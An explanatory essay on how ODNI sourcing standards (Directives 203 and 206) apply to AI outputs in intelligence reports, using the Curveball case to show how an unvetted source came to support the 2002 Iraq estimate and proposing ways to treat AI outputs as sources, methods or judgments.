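# Describing AI outputs as sources in intelligence reports

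## What intelligence reports must say about their sources, and why AI outputs are hard to describe

Finished intelligence is an analytic report that an agency writes for outside readers. An analyst bases it on raw reporting, such as a case officer's cable about a meeting with an agent, the transcript of a telephone call or a satellite photograph. The analyst weighs many such items against one another and writes up the conclusions.

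The main readers of intelligence reports in the United States are decision-makers. Federal law requires the Director of National Intelligence to provide national intelligence to the president, Congress, the heads of executive departments and senior military commanders, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania. The director's office (ODNI) oversees the spy agencies and writes their common rules. Under ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017), agencies should also prioritize, when appropriate, sharing reports with NATO partners and the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and should share with private companies where law and policy allow.

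Few of these readers can check what they read. In *AI and expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Martin (the pen name of a counterintelligence analyst) argues that decision-makers delegate both observation and interpretation to an intelligence service that can go where they cannot. Because they delegate so much, they need a way to judge what the service tells them.

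ODNI's Directive 203 sets standards for analysis in general, and its Directive 206 sets out what a report must say about its sources. ODNI issued the first versions in 2007 and the current ones in January 2015. The Cipher Brief's *Case for analytic tradecraft reform*, an opinion article, says common standards were adopted after the September 11 attacks and the flawed assessment of Iraq's weapons programs. The informant known as Curveball contributed to that assessment with a false account of mobile biological weapons plants.

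### The four devices of Directive 206

Directive 206 is ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*. It applies to reports that rest mainly on intelligence reporting, diplomatic reporting or public information, and each agency nominates the product lines that fall under it. ODNI requires sourcing so that readers can assess the quality and scope of the information behind the analysis and find the sources. Versions for public release carry no sourcing.

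ODNI defines a source broadly as any "originator or discrete parcel of data or information" whose material forms the basis for analysis, contributes to it, affects it or helps in evaluating it. Its examples include a person, a document, a quotation, a database, a tweet and a web page, and the list ends in "etc." The examples do not include a model or algorithm, but the wording does not exclude them.

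An analyst has four devices for telling the reader about sources. The workhorse is the source reference citation, a numbered endnote. The analyst must write one whenever the text cites a source directly ("according to ...") and whenever a particular judgment, estimate, alternative hypothesis or confidence level depends on a source. The endnote must contain:

- the classification of the note itself, of the extracted information and of the whole source document;
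- the originator, author, producer or owner, which for intelligence reporting means the agency that published it or, for a liaison service (a foreign service that shares its reporting), the country of origin;
- an identifier that leads to this source and no other;
- the title, the date and, where there is one, the page number;
- a source descriptor, unless the main text already has it.

Most of this information helps a reader find the source and identify who issued it, but is of very little help in judging whether to believe the source.

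A source descriptor is a short narrative account of whatever affects the quality or credibility of one source. ODNI says it may cover accuracy and completeness, possible denial and deception, the age of the information and whether it is still current, technical elements of collection, and the source's access, validation, motivation, possible bias or expertise. Access means how the source came to be in a position to know. Validation means the checks that he is who he says he is and that nobody else controls him. The analyst picks the factors that bear on the judgment at hand. The descriptor should go in the main text, where a busy reader will see it, and must go in the endnote otherwise.

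The source summary statement describes a report's sources as a whole. It should cover the strengths and weaknesses of the source base, which sources matter most to the key judgments, which ones meaningfully corroborate or contradict each other, and any special expertise behind the assessment. ODNI strongly encourages these statements but does not require them, and says they matter more as sources grow in number and complexity.

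The appended reference citation comes last and is optional. It covers material that relates to the analysis without supporting any specific part of it, such as further reading or a conversation with an outside expert. It must include a classification marking, enough detail for a reader with access to find the material, and a short explanation of why the material is cited. That explanation may note the use of an "analytic technique," so it is one of the few places in the directive where a reader might learn that an analyst used a tool. But analysts may not use this citation for anything that supports a judgment, so they cannot use it for an AI output on which a conclusion depends.

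### Rules that bear on machine outputs

Two provisions of Directive 206 look like clerical detail and turn out to matter a good deal.

ODNI requires analysts to derive descriptors of intelligence and diplomatic sources from the source documents. An analyst who changes a descriptor substantially must say so and give a reason. Analysts may write their own descriptors only for public information that did not arrive through an intelligence community open-source report. Deriving descriptors from source documents makes sense for human sources, since the analyst has usually never met the agent and the officer who runs him has. It also means that a descriptor can be no better than what the collecting service wrote down. For a model's output, there may be no source document, or it may give only the software's name and a date.

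Under the other provision, analysts should cite "the most original source that presents the relevant information" in a form they can use. If a language model has condensed forty cables, the analyst should cite the cables. If a program has marked something in a photograph, the rule favors citing the photograph, provided the analyst can see the thing there too. If a company sells only a score and keeps the records behind it, the score may be the most original source the analyst can get.

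ODNI anticipated new kinds of sources. When the standard endnote elements do not fit a "unique or emergent" type of source, agencies must report this to the office in charge of Directive 206, which then considers whether to issue a supplementary standard. One such standard is public, a December 2024 document on citing public and commercial data. According to Federal News Network, it also covers services that run on AI. The official responsible for open-source intelligence called it "the first of several updates" in GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*.

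If a source is dynamic like a web page, ephemeral like a phone call, or outside an agency's regular storage like a chat transcript, the agency must also keep a record of it for at least a year. For reports with a stated time horizon, such as National Intelligence Estimates, the period is that horizon or five years, whichever is shorter. An AI model's output seems to fall under this rule because it can change from one query to the next, though ODNI wrote the examples with people and web pages in mind.

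### "Sources, data, and methodologies"

ODNI's Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, based on all available intelligence, and in line with nine tradecraft standards. Agencies must regularly review their own reports against those nine standards. The first requires a report to properly describe the quality and credibility of its underlying "sources, data, and methodologies."

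ODNI gives more guidance on describing sources than on describing methodologies. For sources, it refers to the descriptors in Directive 206 and repeats that directive's list of factors, from accuracy to expertise. For methodologies, it says that reports should identify the ones on which judgments rest, but it gives no list of factors and no standard format. This did little harm while a methodology was something the analyst carried out and could explain, such as comparing rival hypotheses in a table. A model that an outside company built and trained is harder to explain, and the analyst must still describe its quality and credibility without a standard way to do so.

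Two more of the nine standards depend on the first. One requires reports to separate underlying information from assumptions, which ODNI defines as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument," and from judgments, which are conclusions drawn from information, analysis and assumptions together. The other requires them to explain uncertainty. For likelihood, analysts choose from fixed terms tied to percentages, from "almost no chance" (1 to 5 percent) to "almost certain" (95 to 99 percent). Confidence in a judgment is separate and may rest in part on the quantity and quality of the source material. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. If a source is poorly described, a "high confidence" judgment may be less well supported than the reader supposes.

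### Revisions since 2015

Neither directive appears to have changed in substance in 2025 or 2026. ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included both in July 2026, under a notice that the community's policies were "under review for compliance with Executive direction." ODNI has since stopped updating the website that carried the list. The Federation of American Scientists' independent list, also titled *Intelligence Community Directives*, dates Directive 203 to January 2, 2015, and Directive 206 to January 22, 2015. It records 2025 amendments to directives on workplace harassment and on employees with disabilities, but none to these two.

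The omission from the independent list is weaker evidence than it looks, because the list also leaves out amendments that Directive 203 certainly received. ODNI's own copy opens with two of these, neither of which concerns sourcing. One makes the office's analytic ombuds an independent position, and the other requires annual training in the standards.

The policy around the two directives has changed. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also known as Directive 505, tells agencies to build and deploy AI, when relevant, so that staff can follow Directives 203 and 206, but it does not change the wording of either. In March 2026 ODNI was working on a further policy framework and standards, and Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) describes their aim as faster adoption for cybersecurity and other technology.

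In February 2026, the CIA announced that its director had ordered 19 finished products retracted or substantively revised because they fell short of standards for tradecraft and political independence (CIA, 2026). This is evidence that the old standards are still enforced, but weaker evidence that anyone enforces the sourcing rules in particular.

The Cipher Brief's article argues that these standards are overdue for an overhaul because they suit a world of scarce, secret information and long written reports. It says they should also cover the data that goes into an AI system, a record of the prompts, and the reasons for choosing one model over another. This criticism is fair about methods but less so about sources, because the definition of a source already includes tweets and database records. The descriptor is more of a problem for AI outputs, because its factors assume that someone knows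 the relevant facts about the source.

### A flag, a score and a summary

AI is already more than a search aid. CIA Deputy Director Michael Ellis said on April 9, 2026, that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) made the stronger claim that no human was involved. Whether Directive 206 would cover such a report depends on what the CIA did with it. The directive applies only to designated product lines, and ODNI defines a disseminated product as one that an agency's analytic component creates and that the agency reviews or validates, then sends to readers outside the agency.

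More often, a person writes the report and includes a smaller AI output in it. Such an output is opaque when the analyst cannot inspect what it is based on. Three examples cover many of these cases.

An image classifier is a program that has learned from labeled pictures to sort new ones. It can mark part of a satellite photograph as a probable missile launcher, usually with a numerical score. The analyst can at least look at the same photograph.

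A risk score is a single number given to a person, company or ship, such as 87 out of 100 for the likelihood that a tanker is evading sanctions. It may be based on many records, none of which the analyst sees. The scale also needs explaining, because 87 might be a probability, a ranking against other ships or a sum of points.

A language model's summary of a stack of documents is ordinary prose. Of the three, it looks most like something a colleague wrote, which is part of the difficulty. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (*Studies in Intelligence*, June 2026) warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. A summary can also omit the details that source descriptors exist to preserve. For example, it might say that forty cables agree without mentioning that thirty of them came from one agent, which would make the agreement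 seem like stronger evidence than it is.

### Four reasons an analyst cannot see inside

AI systems can be opaque for at least four reasons, and these call for different remedies. People often call all such systems "black boxes," but the term doesn't distinguish among the reasons.

A large neural network's outputs are hard to explain because it computes them using millions or billions of numbers set during training. Even engineers who can see every number can struggle to say why one photograph was labeled "launcher" and a similar one was not. Access through a contract or security clearance doesn't solve this problem, but an agency can test the model on cases where the agency already knows the right answer.

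A vendor may know which images it trained the model on and how often the model makes mistakes over desert terrain, but withhold this information because it considers it a trade secret or because the buyer didn't ask for it in the contract. Since the vendor could provide the information, this is largely a procurement problem.

**Classification.** Sometimes the analyst lacks clearance for facts that another government office holds, or has clearance that the reader lacks. ODNI allows analysts to leave elements out of an endnote to keep it from exceeding the classification of the main text, as long as an authorized reader could still find the source. Under Directive 505, if an AI model could reveal the classified data it has processed, its outputs carry by default the highest classification of any of that data. The person who needs a complete description may therefore not be cleared to read it.

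AI may have processed intelligence before it reaches the analyst, who may not know it. A machine might have transcribed and translated an intercept that the analyst assumes a linguist translated, or a filter might have discarded nine messages in ten and left no record of them. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* reports that the CIA tested 300 AI projects in a year, in areas that included data processing and translation, so both cases are plausible. ODNI requires agencies to tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, except where operations, security or the protection of sources and methods prevent it. Those exceptions could cover a good deal of secret collection.

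Upstream processing is in one respect the worst of the four causes, because an analyst who does not know that a model processed the text will write a confident descriptor for the wrong thing. When the obstacle is a secretive vendor or a classified training set, the analyst knows that something is missing and can write that down. The causes also combine. For example, a commercial network that is too complex to interpret, supplied under contract to a secret program, may have ranked the intercepts before anyone opened them.

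### An agent's report beside a classifier's flag

An invented case shows where the descriptor falls short. A shipping clerk who secretly works for the CIA reports that he saw two missile launchers come off a freighter on March 3. A commercial classifier, run on a satellite photograph of the same port from the same day, flags a "probable launcher" and attaches the figure 0.91. The analyst has the photograph, the flag and the name of the product. The table applies the factors in Directive 206 to the clerk's report and the classifier's flag.

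| Factor | The clerk's report | The classifier's flag |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Most of his earlier reports held up | Blank without test results on similar pictures |
| Completeness | He saw one quay during one shift | The photograph's coverage; blank on what the model misses |
| Possible deception | His case officer has looked for signs that local security controls him | Blank: nobody has said whether a decoy would fool it |
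| Age | Seen March 3, reported March 9 | The date of the photograph; blank on the age of the training data |
| Technical elements of collection | A meeting in person, through an interpreter | The sensor, resolution and angle |
| Access | Firsthand; he works on the quay | No direct equivalent |
| Validation | The CIA has confirmed his identity and job | Blank |
| Motivation | Money, and a grudge against his employer | None in the model; the vendor wants sales |
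| Possible bias | He tends to exaggerate foreign involvement | Blank |
| Expertise | No military training; he could mistake a crane truck for a launcher | Blank on what examples it learned from |

The clerk is far from an ideal witness, but a reader who learns these things about him can sensibly discount his report. For the classifier, the only firm details are the date, coverage and sensor. These describe the photograph, and they would be the same whether the classifier was excellent or useless.

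The gaps also have different causes. Accuracy, validation and bias are blank because nobody has given the analyst test results, though someone could. Motivation is a poor fit for a classifier, which has no personal or financial motives, so "none known" would be true but uninformative. The 0.91 doesn't fit under any heading, including accuracy, because it is the model's own figure about its own answer and does not by itself establish how often such flags are right.

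The entries in the clerk's column came from the CIA officers who ran him, and the analyst copied them across as Directive 206 requires. If a foreign service had run the clerk and kept American officers from questioning him, as happened with Curveball, the report might still have arrived with something under most of these headings, but the analyst could not have told which entries anyone had checked.

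## Curveball: how an unvetted source came to support a national estimate

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies told the president and Congress with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. The evidence came largely from an Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, whom no American officer had been able to question. The agencies withdrew all of his reports in May 2004, fourteen months after the invasion of Iraq.

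Two official inquiries reviewed the files. The Senate intelligence committee reported in 2004, and a commission appointed by President Bush reported in 2005. *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*, published in the Los Angeles Times in November 2005, noted that the commission did not interview Curveball or his German handlers. The newspaper's reporters interviewed five senior German intelligence officials, whose account conflicts with the American one in several places.

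### A story that analysts expected

Iraq had run a large biological weapons program before the 1991 Gulf War and hid it from United Nations inspectors until 1995. US agencies had badly underestimated the program. The inspectors suspected that Iraq was using trucks as mobile production sites, but they never found one. In 1994, according to the Los Angeles Times, they acted on an Israeli tip and stopped trucks marked "Tip Top Ice Cream", but the trucks were carrying ice cream. After the inspectors left in December 1998, the CIA had no source in Iraq who could report on weapons programs.

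An informant who described mobile plants therefore supplied what analysts were missing. A State Department analyst later told Senate staff that specialists found the idea of mobile plants appealing because it fit the direction they thought such programs were taking worldwide. The analyst called this "kind of like a built-in bias."

### From Munich to Washington

Curveball flew to Munich in November 1999 and applied for asylum. He first told German officials that he had embezzled government money and faced prison at home. At a refugee center near Nuremberg, he changed his story and told Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, that he had led a team that equipped trucks to produce biological agents. The BND assigned him two case officers and a group of scientists, who questioned him from January 2000 to September 2001.

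The BND shared the results with the Defense HUMINT Service, the part of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) that gathered intelligence from people. But it would not let Americans question him, and explained that he disliked Americans and spoke no English. His account reached Washington in stages:

1. Curveball spoke to the BND in Arabic through an interpreter, sometimes in English, and later partly in German.
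2. BND officers wrote up the interviews in German.
3. A Defense HUMINT team in Munich translated the German into English and wrote its own summaries.
4. Defense HUMINT's headquarters in Virginia sent the summaries to other agencies, and above all to WINPAC, the CIA's center for analyzing foreign weapons programs.
5. CIA artists turned Curveball's rough sketches into detailed drawings, which analysts then studied.

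A former CIA operations official told the Los Angeles Times that with so much translating and commenting, the reporting could have "gotten sexed up by accident."

The reports all carried one man's account, but published counts of them differ. Defense HUMINT sent out 95. The CIA issued six more through its own channels, five in 2000 and one after it finally interviewed Curveball in March 2004, for a total of 101. The Senate committee received 112 by one of its own counts and 95 by another. "About 100" is a safe figure.

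The Americans and Germans don't even agree on what Curveball claimed. According to the American files, he said he was present at a production run in 1998 when an accident killed 12 people. The German officials told the Los Angeles Times that he never claimed to have made biological agents or to have seen anyone else make them. They said he had visited only one of the sites he named and had only heard rumors of an accident.

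Defense HUMINT briefly took something like the German position. In December 2003 it told the Senate committee that Curveball had never claimed his project produced biological agents, but it withdrew the statement some weeks later. The officer who wrote the statement had been mainly responsible for collecting Curveball's reports, and he said he had misread some of them in his haste. The correction is evidence against the German version, since it reflects what the reports contain. But the reports were English translations of German summaries, so they cannot establish what Curveball said.

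### "Conduit"

Defense HUMINT did not attempt asset validation, which would have meant checking Curveball's identity, access and reliability, and whether anyone else controlled him. Its officials told the commission that they saw the service as just a "conduit" for his reports. They believed that validation was the analysts' job, and that analysts did it by finding the information credible.

WINPAC's analysts did examine the information. In early 2000 they compared it with earlier intelligence, including satellite imagery, and judged it plausible. Imagery analysts located the sites that Curveball had named, and outside specialists thought the design he described was workable. These checks all concerned the content of the reports. They could show that the story was consistent and technically possible, but not that Curveball had taken part in what he described, because an engineer can describe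 a workable machine that nobody has built, and a satellite photograph of a building does not show what happened inside. An analyst who cannot see how an AI model produced its output is also left with only the content to check.

Defense HUMINT argued that it could not validate Curveball because it could not meet him. The commission accepted that one service can hardly demand access to another's source, but it did not think this excused Defense HUMINT from trying to validate him. Collectors can often learn something useful about a liaison service's source from a distance, and the CIA's Directorate of Operations, which runs human spying, routinely tried to do so.

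Because of this division of labor, Defense HUMINT took the analysts' enthusiasm as validation, and anyone who read the analysts' reports could easily assume that the collectors had already vetted Curveball.

### The one American who met him

One American did meet Curveball before the war, although people often say that none did. In May 2000 a Defense Department employee on loan to the Directorate of Operations saw him in Germany for medical tests. If Curveball had been near an accident with a biological agent, the tests might show that he had been exposed or vaccinated. The results were inconclusive.

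According to the Los Angeles Times, the American was a doctor, and the Germans introduced him to Curveball as a German. He kept silent because he wasn't fluent in German, so it is still true that no American had questioned Curveball.

The visitor still came away with doubts. Curveball appeared to have a bad hangover, and he spoke excellent English to others in the room. The visitor mentioned his impressions informally at the CIA, and WINPAC's analysts knew that he suspected Curveball had a drinking problem, which German officials deny. A hangover is weak evidence that someone is lying. Curveball's English seems more important, because it meant that one of the BND's reasons for refusing access to him was untrue.

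The visitor sent an email about Curveball in December 2002. He wrote again on February 4, 2003, after reading a draft of the speech Secretary of State Colin Powell was to give at the United Nations the next day. This time he questioned whether the information was valid. A CIA manager replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said." The manager later told Senate staff that this was a personal impression from reading the newspapers, and that colleagues had already heard the objections many times.

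### Two foreign warnings and a wall

In early 2001 the BND told CIA operations officers that Curveball was "out of control" and that it could not find him. WINPAC's Iraq analysts learned of this, but analysts at other agencies did not, because the CIA kept the messages to itself.

In April 2002 a second foreign service, which the Los Angeles Times identifies as Britain's MI6, told the CIA that it was inclined to believe a significant part of Curveball's reporting because the technical descriptions were so detailed. But it was not convinced that he was "wholly reliable," and it thought some of his behavior was typical of people it would normally judge to be fabricators. Both foreign services continued to back the reporting officially. WINPAC's analysts also saw the British message and remained confident in him.

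Physical evidence also contradicted Curveball's account. He had built the Germans a model of Djerf al-Naddaf, the site near Baghdad where he said he had worked, and had shown them how trucks drove in and out of a building there. Satellite photographs showed a wall across the trucks' path, as two foreign services pointed out in 2001.

The analysts had some reason to discount the wall. Information from 1998 indicated that the Iraqis had broken through part of it and then rebuilt it, so most analysts concluded that it was temporary. They also speculated that Iraq had put it up to fool American satellites. United Nations inspectors who reached the site in February 2003 found a permanent structure, which American analysts later described as solid and six feet high.

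Analysts reasonably suspected deception, given Iraq's record, but they could use that suspicion to explain away any result. No satellite photograph showed a mobile plant at the sites Curveball had named, and they attributed this to concealment. In September 2001 the CIA wrote to the secretary of defense that years of fruitless searches by inspectors "indicate they are well hidden." The commission remarked that the analysts never seemed to consider the simpler explanation that the plants did not exist.

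### The sources who seemed to confirm him

Three other people had reported on mobile facilities, and analysts believed that they corroborated Curveball.

One was an Iraqi civil engineer who was also seeking asylum. In June 2001 he provided a single report about transportable production facilities. He took it back in October 2003, but Defense HUMINT had still not recalled or corrected the report when the commission finished its work in 2005. (To recall a report is to withdraw it formally, so that later products stop relying on it.)

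Another man described production units on trucks and railway cars. The commission counted one such report from him, while the Senate committee received eight. The CIA later discovered that he was not the direct source of the information it had attributed to him.

The case of a former Iraqi major is the most instructive, because the agencies had discovered his deception before they wrote the estimate. The Iraqi National Congress, an exile group opposed to Saddam Hussein, brought him to the DIA in February 2002. His one report concerned mobile research laboratories, not production plants. The officer who questioned him thought much of his information was embellished and that someone had coached him. Yet the DIA's report described him as "considered reliable" and left out the officer's suspicions.

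In May 2002 Defense HUMINT issued a fabrication notice, a warning that the major had made things up. It did not recall his report or attach the notice to it, so the report stayed in analysts' databases unchanged. To avoid using it, an analyst had to remember the notice and recognize that the report came from the same man, which was not always obvious from the text. Analysts were using it again by July. The October estimate cited the major's claim to a *Vanity Fair* article that had quoted him as an unnamed defector.

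The claim then went into Powell's speech. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the fabrication notice attended two of the meetings held to check the speech, but did not realize that the source under discussion was the major.

The Los Angeles Times calls all three men frauds. The label fits the major, but the public evidence about the other two is a retraction and a misattributed report, which are damaging but do not establish fraud.

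These sources also reassured the Germans. BND officials told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans kept assuring them that three or four sources supported Curveball's story. CIA managers took comfort from the BND's official support, so each service had reason to overestimate what the other knew.

### How the wording hardened

The agencies' language became steadily more certain over two years:

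| Date | Document or speaker | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | Assessment of Iraq's weapons programs | "We cannot confirm" production, but "credible reporting from a single source suggests" it |
| October 2001 | WINPAC report | Iraq "continues to produce" biological agents |
| July 2002 | Report to senior policymakers | Iraq has transportable production facilities "according to defectors" |
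| September 2002 | CIA director George Tenet, to Senate committees | "We know" that Iraq has developed mobile production |
| October 2002 | National Intelligence Estimate | "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons" |

The description of the sources changed along with the verbs. In December 2000 a reader could see that there was one source. By October 2002 the estimate attributed its claims about the mobile plants to "multiple" sources, although Curveball had supplied about 100 reports and the others only a handful.

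Very little of this came from new evidence. The BND had finished questioning Curveball in September 2001, and the evidence that arrived afterward was mainly the major's false report. But the climate had changed after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed. The Los Angeles Times reported that the CIA also calculated what seven mobile plants could produce running nonstop. According to the German account, Curveball had claimed firsthand knowledge of only one of them.

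The estimate was also rushed. A National Intelligence Estimate is the agencies' most authoritative joint judgment and typically takes three to six months to produce. Senators asked for this one in September 2002, while Congress was debating the use of force. The officials in charge circulated a draft on September 23, and the agency heads approved the final text on October 1. To save time, the drafters built the biological section from earlier papers and skipped the usual review by outside experts.

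The unqualified statement that Iraq had biological weapons appeared in the estimate's key judgments, the part that busy people read, but not in its main text. A CIA analyst later told Senate staff that the statement should have included the words "we assess." Without them, readers had no sign that it was a conclusion rather than an established fact.

The estimate also misled readers by describing Curveball as a defector "deemed credible" by the intelligence community. The commission found that "credible" apparently meant only that his reports were technically plausible, but a reader from outside the field would take it to mean that the man himself was trustworthy.

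A State Department analyst told Senate staff that without Curveball, one could honestly say only that Iraq had a motive for a mobile program and was trying to buy parts that would support one.

### Who warned whom

The doubts grew more serious around the time of the estimate. In late September or early October 2002, Tyler Drumheller, who ran CIA spying in Europe, had lunch with the BND's representative in Washington and asked for access to Curveball. According to Drumheller, the representative said that Curveball had suffered a breakdown, was "crazy" and was probably a fabricator, and warned that the BND would deny all this if anyone asked officially. The representative declined to discuss the lunch with the Los Angeles Times. Drumheller passed the warning on but didn't think it very important at the time, because he assumed the agencies had plenty of other evidence.

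On December 19, 2002, an aide to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, held a meeting to settle how far to trust Curveball. The operations officer responsible for Germany argued that nobody had vetted Curveball properly and that the agency should not rely on him. WINPAC's analyst answered that his information was detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. The officer thought the other source confirmed only that Curveball had been to certain places, and suspected that Curveball had taken some of his details from public material. According to the Los Angeles Times, when the analyst said in one of these arguments that she had confirmed many details on the internet, the officer shouted back that Curveball had got them there too.

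The aide sided with the analyst. His written summary played down the doubts but recorded that the Germans refused access and might be lowering their opinion of the source. On January 27, 2003, the CIA's station in Germany reported that the BND had been unable to verify Curveball's information and urged caution about using it. Nine days later, Powell told the Security Council about an "eyewitness" to Iraq's mobile plants. Powell told the Los Angeles Times that he had pressed the CIA hard on this claim, that the agency had stood by it, and that no one had mentioned the internal argument.

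Accounts differ on whether McLaughlin knew. Drumheller says he told McLaughlin shortly before the speech that Curveball might be a fabricator, and that McLaughlin replied, "Oh my! I hope that's not true." Two colleagues remembered Drumheller describing the conversation afterward. McLaughlin said in April 2005 that he had no memory of it. It was not on his calendar and nobody had sent him the warning in writing, and he said he would never have allowed Powell to use the material if he had known. Drumheller says he also warned Tenet by telephone the night before the speech, which Tenet denied.

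The commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard doubts in some form, but less sure that he had heard them in full. It found no evidence that CIA leaders passed them to Powell. It also noticed that the criticism became milder when officers wrote it down and as it moved up the hierarchy.

McLaughlin reasonably argued in his own defense that if a BND officer had called Curveball a fabricator in the autumn of 2002, someone should have immediately issued a formal notice and withdrawn some or all of the reports. No one did so before, during or after the preparation of the estimate. Whoever's memory is right, the file contained no record of a warning over lunch for later analysts to find.

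The Germans insist that they always told the Americans the reports were unproven. But the BND took part in a 2001 conference of four intelligence services that judged Curveball's core reporting reliable, and in December 2002 it agreed to public use of his information while still refusing access to him. The BND probably expressed doubts in private and support in public. The CIA's leaders gave more weight to the public support.

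### The recall

Evidence gathered in Iraq contradicted Curveball's story. United Nations inspectors who visited Djerf al-Naddaf in February 2003 found the wall, and their samples showed no trace of biological agents. After the invasion, American investigators learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret program began. Travel records showed he was outside Iraq at the time of the supposed accident.

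Most analysts had lost confidence in Curveball by January 2004, but CIA managers wanted to finish the search in Iraq and question him before disowning him. Analysts said the managers also worried about how a reversal would look. The BND finally allowed an interview in March 2004, and Curveball could not explain the wall. In May, the CIA and Defense HUMINT recalled all of his reports. The CIA's notice stated that he "appears to be fabricating in this stream of reporting."

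Tracking down the raw reports took more than a month, according to the Los Angeles Times. Finding the finished intelligence that relied on them was harder, because the agencies had no electronic record of which sources each paper or briefing had used. They still had no such record in 2005, although Defense HUMINT had by then begun attaching fabrication and recall notices to the reports themselves.

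The Senate committee concluded that the estimate overstated what the agencies knew about Iraq's biological weapons and did not explain the uncertainties. It also found that the CIA had withheld important information about Curveball's reliability from analysts elsewhere who needed it, and it criticized Defense HUMINT for "serious lapses." The commission also criticized Defense HUMINT, and it faulted the estimate for not making clear to policymakers how completely it depended on one troubled source. But it thought the deeper error was that analysts were so sure of Iraq's intentions that they considered one unvetted man's word sufficient.

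### What a descriptor could have said in October 2002

Directive 206 did not yet exist, but nothing stopped the agencies from describing Curveball accurately. The facts were scattered among several offices, and no single analyst necessarily had them all. Drumheller's lunch took place too close to the estimate, on too uncertain a date, to count as something the drafters should have known. Even without it, the agencies had enough between them to tell readers that:

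- almost all the detail about mobile plants came from one man, who had given no new information since September 2001;
- he was an asylum seeker when he told his story, and so had a personal reason to seem valuable;
- a liaison service controlled access to him, and no American had questioned him;
- no US agency had confirmed his identity, his job or his access to a weapons program;
- his account had passed through at least two translations;
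- the one American who had met him came away with doubts, and medical tests had not confirmed his story about an accident;
- analysts called him "credible" because his reports were technically plausible, not because anyone had checked his honesty;
- the service handling him had at one point lost track of him, and a second service believed much of his reporting but doubted his reliability;
- satellite photographs showed a wall where he said trucks had driven, which most analysts thought was temporary, and no photograph showed a mobile plant;
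- two other people had reported mobile production in much less detail, and a third, who had described mobile laboratories, was the subject of a fabrication notice and lent no support.

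## Deciding whether the output is a source, a method or a judgment

An AI output is harder to classify than an informant such as Curveball, who was clearly a source. The analyst first has to decide whether the output is a source, a method or a judgment, because ODNI's directives set different requirements for each. A source needs a descriptor, a method needs an account of its quality, and a judgment needs the reasoning behind it.

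Broad labels hide these differences. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), which British intelligence bodies commissioned from CETaS, a research center at the Alan Turing Institute, uses "AI-enriched intelligence" for any insight that comes partly or wholly from machine learning or generative AI. The term would cover a photograph flagged by software, a translated phone call and a forecast of war, though a reader needs different information about each.

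| Treatment | Suits an output that | The reader needs to know | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Reports something the analyst cannot confirm from the original material | What produced it, how often such outputs are right, what it tends to miss | An endnote makes a guess look like evidence |
| Method | Converts material that a person could still check | That a machine did the work, how well it handles such material, whether anyone checked the crucial part | Readers take the converted version for the original |
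| Judgment | Draws a conclusion that goes beyond the material | The evidence, assumptions and alternatives behind it | The analyst signs a conclusion she cannot defend |

Whether an output is a source, a method or a judgment depends much more on how the analyst uses it in the argument than on the software that produced it. An analyst might use one language model to translate a letter, extract its dates and speculate about the writer's plans, but would need to explain each result to the reader differently.

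### A classifier's flag as a source

SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a joint study by an American policy group and an Australian one, argues for treating some models as sources. AI may find patterns that no analyst can verify by hand, so an agency must either risk acting on an unchecked pattern or risk an intelligence failure by not using the AI. When no full explanation is available, SCSP suggests assessing the AI much as agencies assess a human source, by its past performance and the context in which it works. People would also spot-check random inputs and look for corroboration elsewhere.

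Pangea Research's *Sourcing for OSINT*, a guide to open-source intelligence, interprets ODNI's December 2024 citation standard in the same way. It equates a model's training data with a human source's access, and the model's accuracy rate with the source's reliability. The second comparison works better than the first. An agent's access puts him near the event, but a classifier gets its information about a port from the photograph, not from its training data. Training data is closer to expertise, since it determines what the classifier has learned to recognize.

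The classifier gave the "probable launcher" at the port a score of 0.91, and the analyst opens the photograph to check. If she can see the launcher herself, she cites the photograph and treats the flag as only a lead. If a tarpaulin covers the vehicle and she can make out only a long truck, the photograph supports "long truck" and only the classifier supports "launcher." The flag then needs its own citation and descriptor. The descriptor should tell the reader that a person could not confirm the label and that no one has supplied test results for covered vehicles.

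The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite imagery, already sends out products that no person has touched. According to Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'*, it labels them "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). The label includes a matrix showing whether a machine interpreted the image, distributed the product or did both. This distinction is useful because automatic distribution of a human's work raises few doubts about its content. NGA would not release the label's full text, but the features its director described concern the machine's role. A reader would also need to know how well the machine performs.

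### A machine translation as a method

Ellison (2026), in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, separates "AI-facilitated" outputs, which analysts could have produced themselves given enough time, from "AI-generated" ones, which they could not. The distinction matters for checking, because people can redo a sample of an AI-facilitated task by hand and compare the results. Translation is usually AI-facilitated.

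Suppose a program translates a line from an intercepted Russian call as "The products arrive Thursday." The word translated as "products," *izdeliya*, can mean manufactured goods of any kind, but the arms industry also uses it for weapons. The call is the source, and its descriptor covers who was speaking and how the agency obtained it. The program is a method, so the report should state that a machine translated the call, how well the program handles Russian telephone speech, and whether a linguist has checked this line. An accuracy figure is an average over many sentences, so when a judgment depends on one word, having a linguist listen to the recording is more useful.

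A machine translation can no longer be treated as a method if nobody available knows the language. The case is then like that of the covered truck, because the analyst cannot read the original and has to rely on the machine translation for what it contains.

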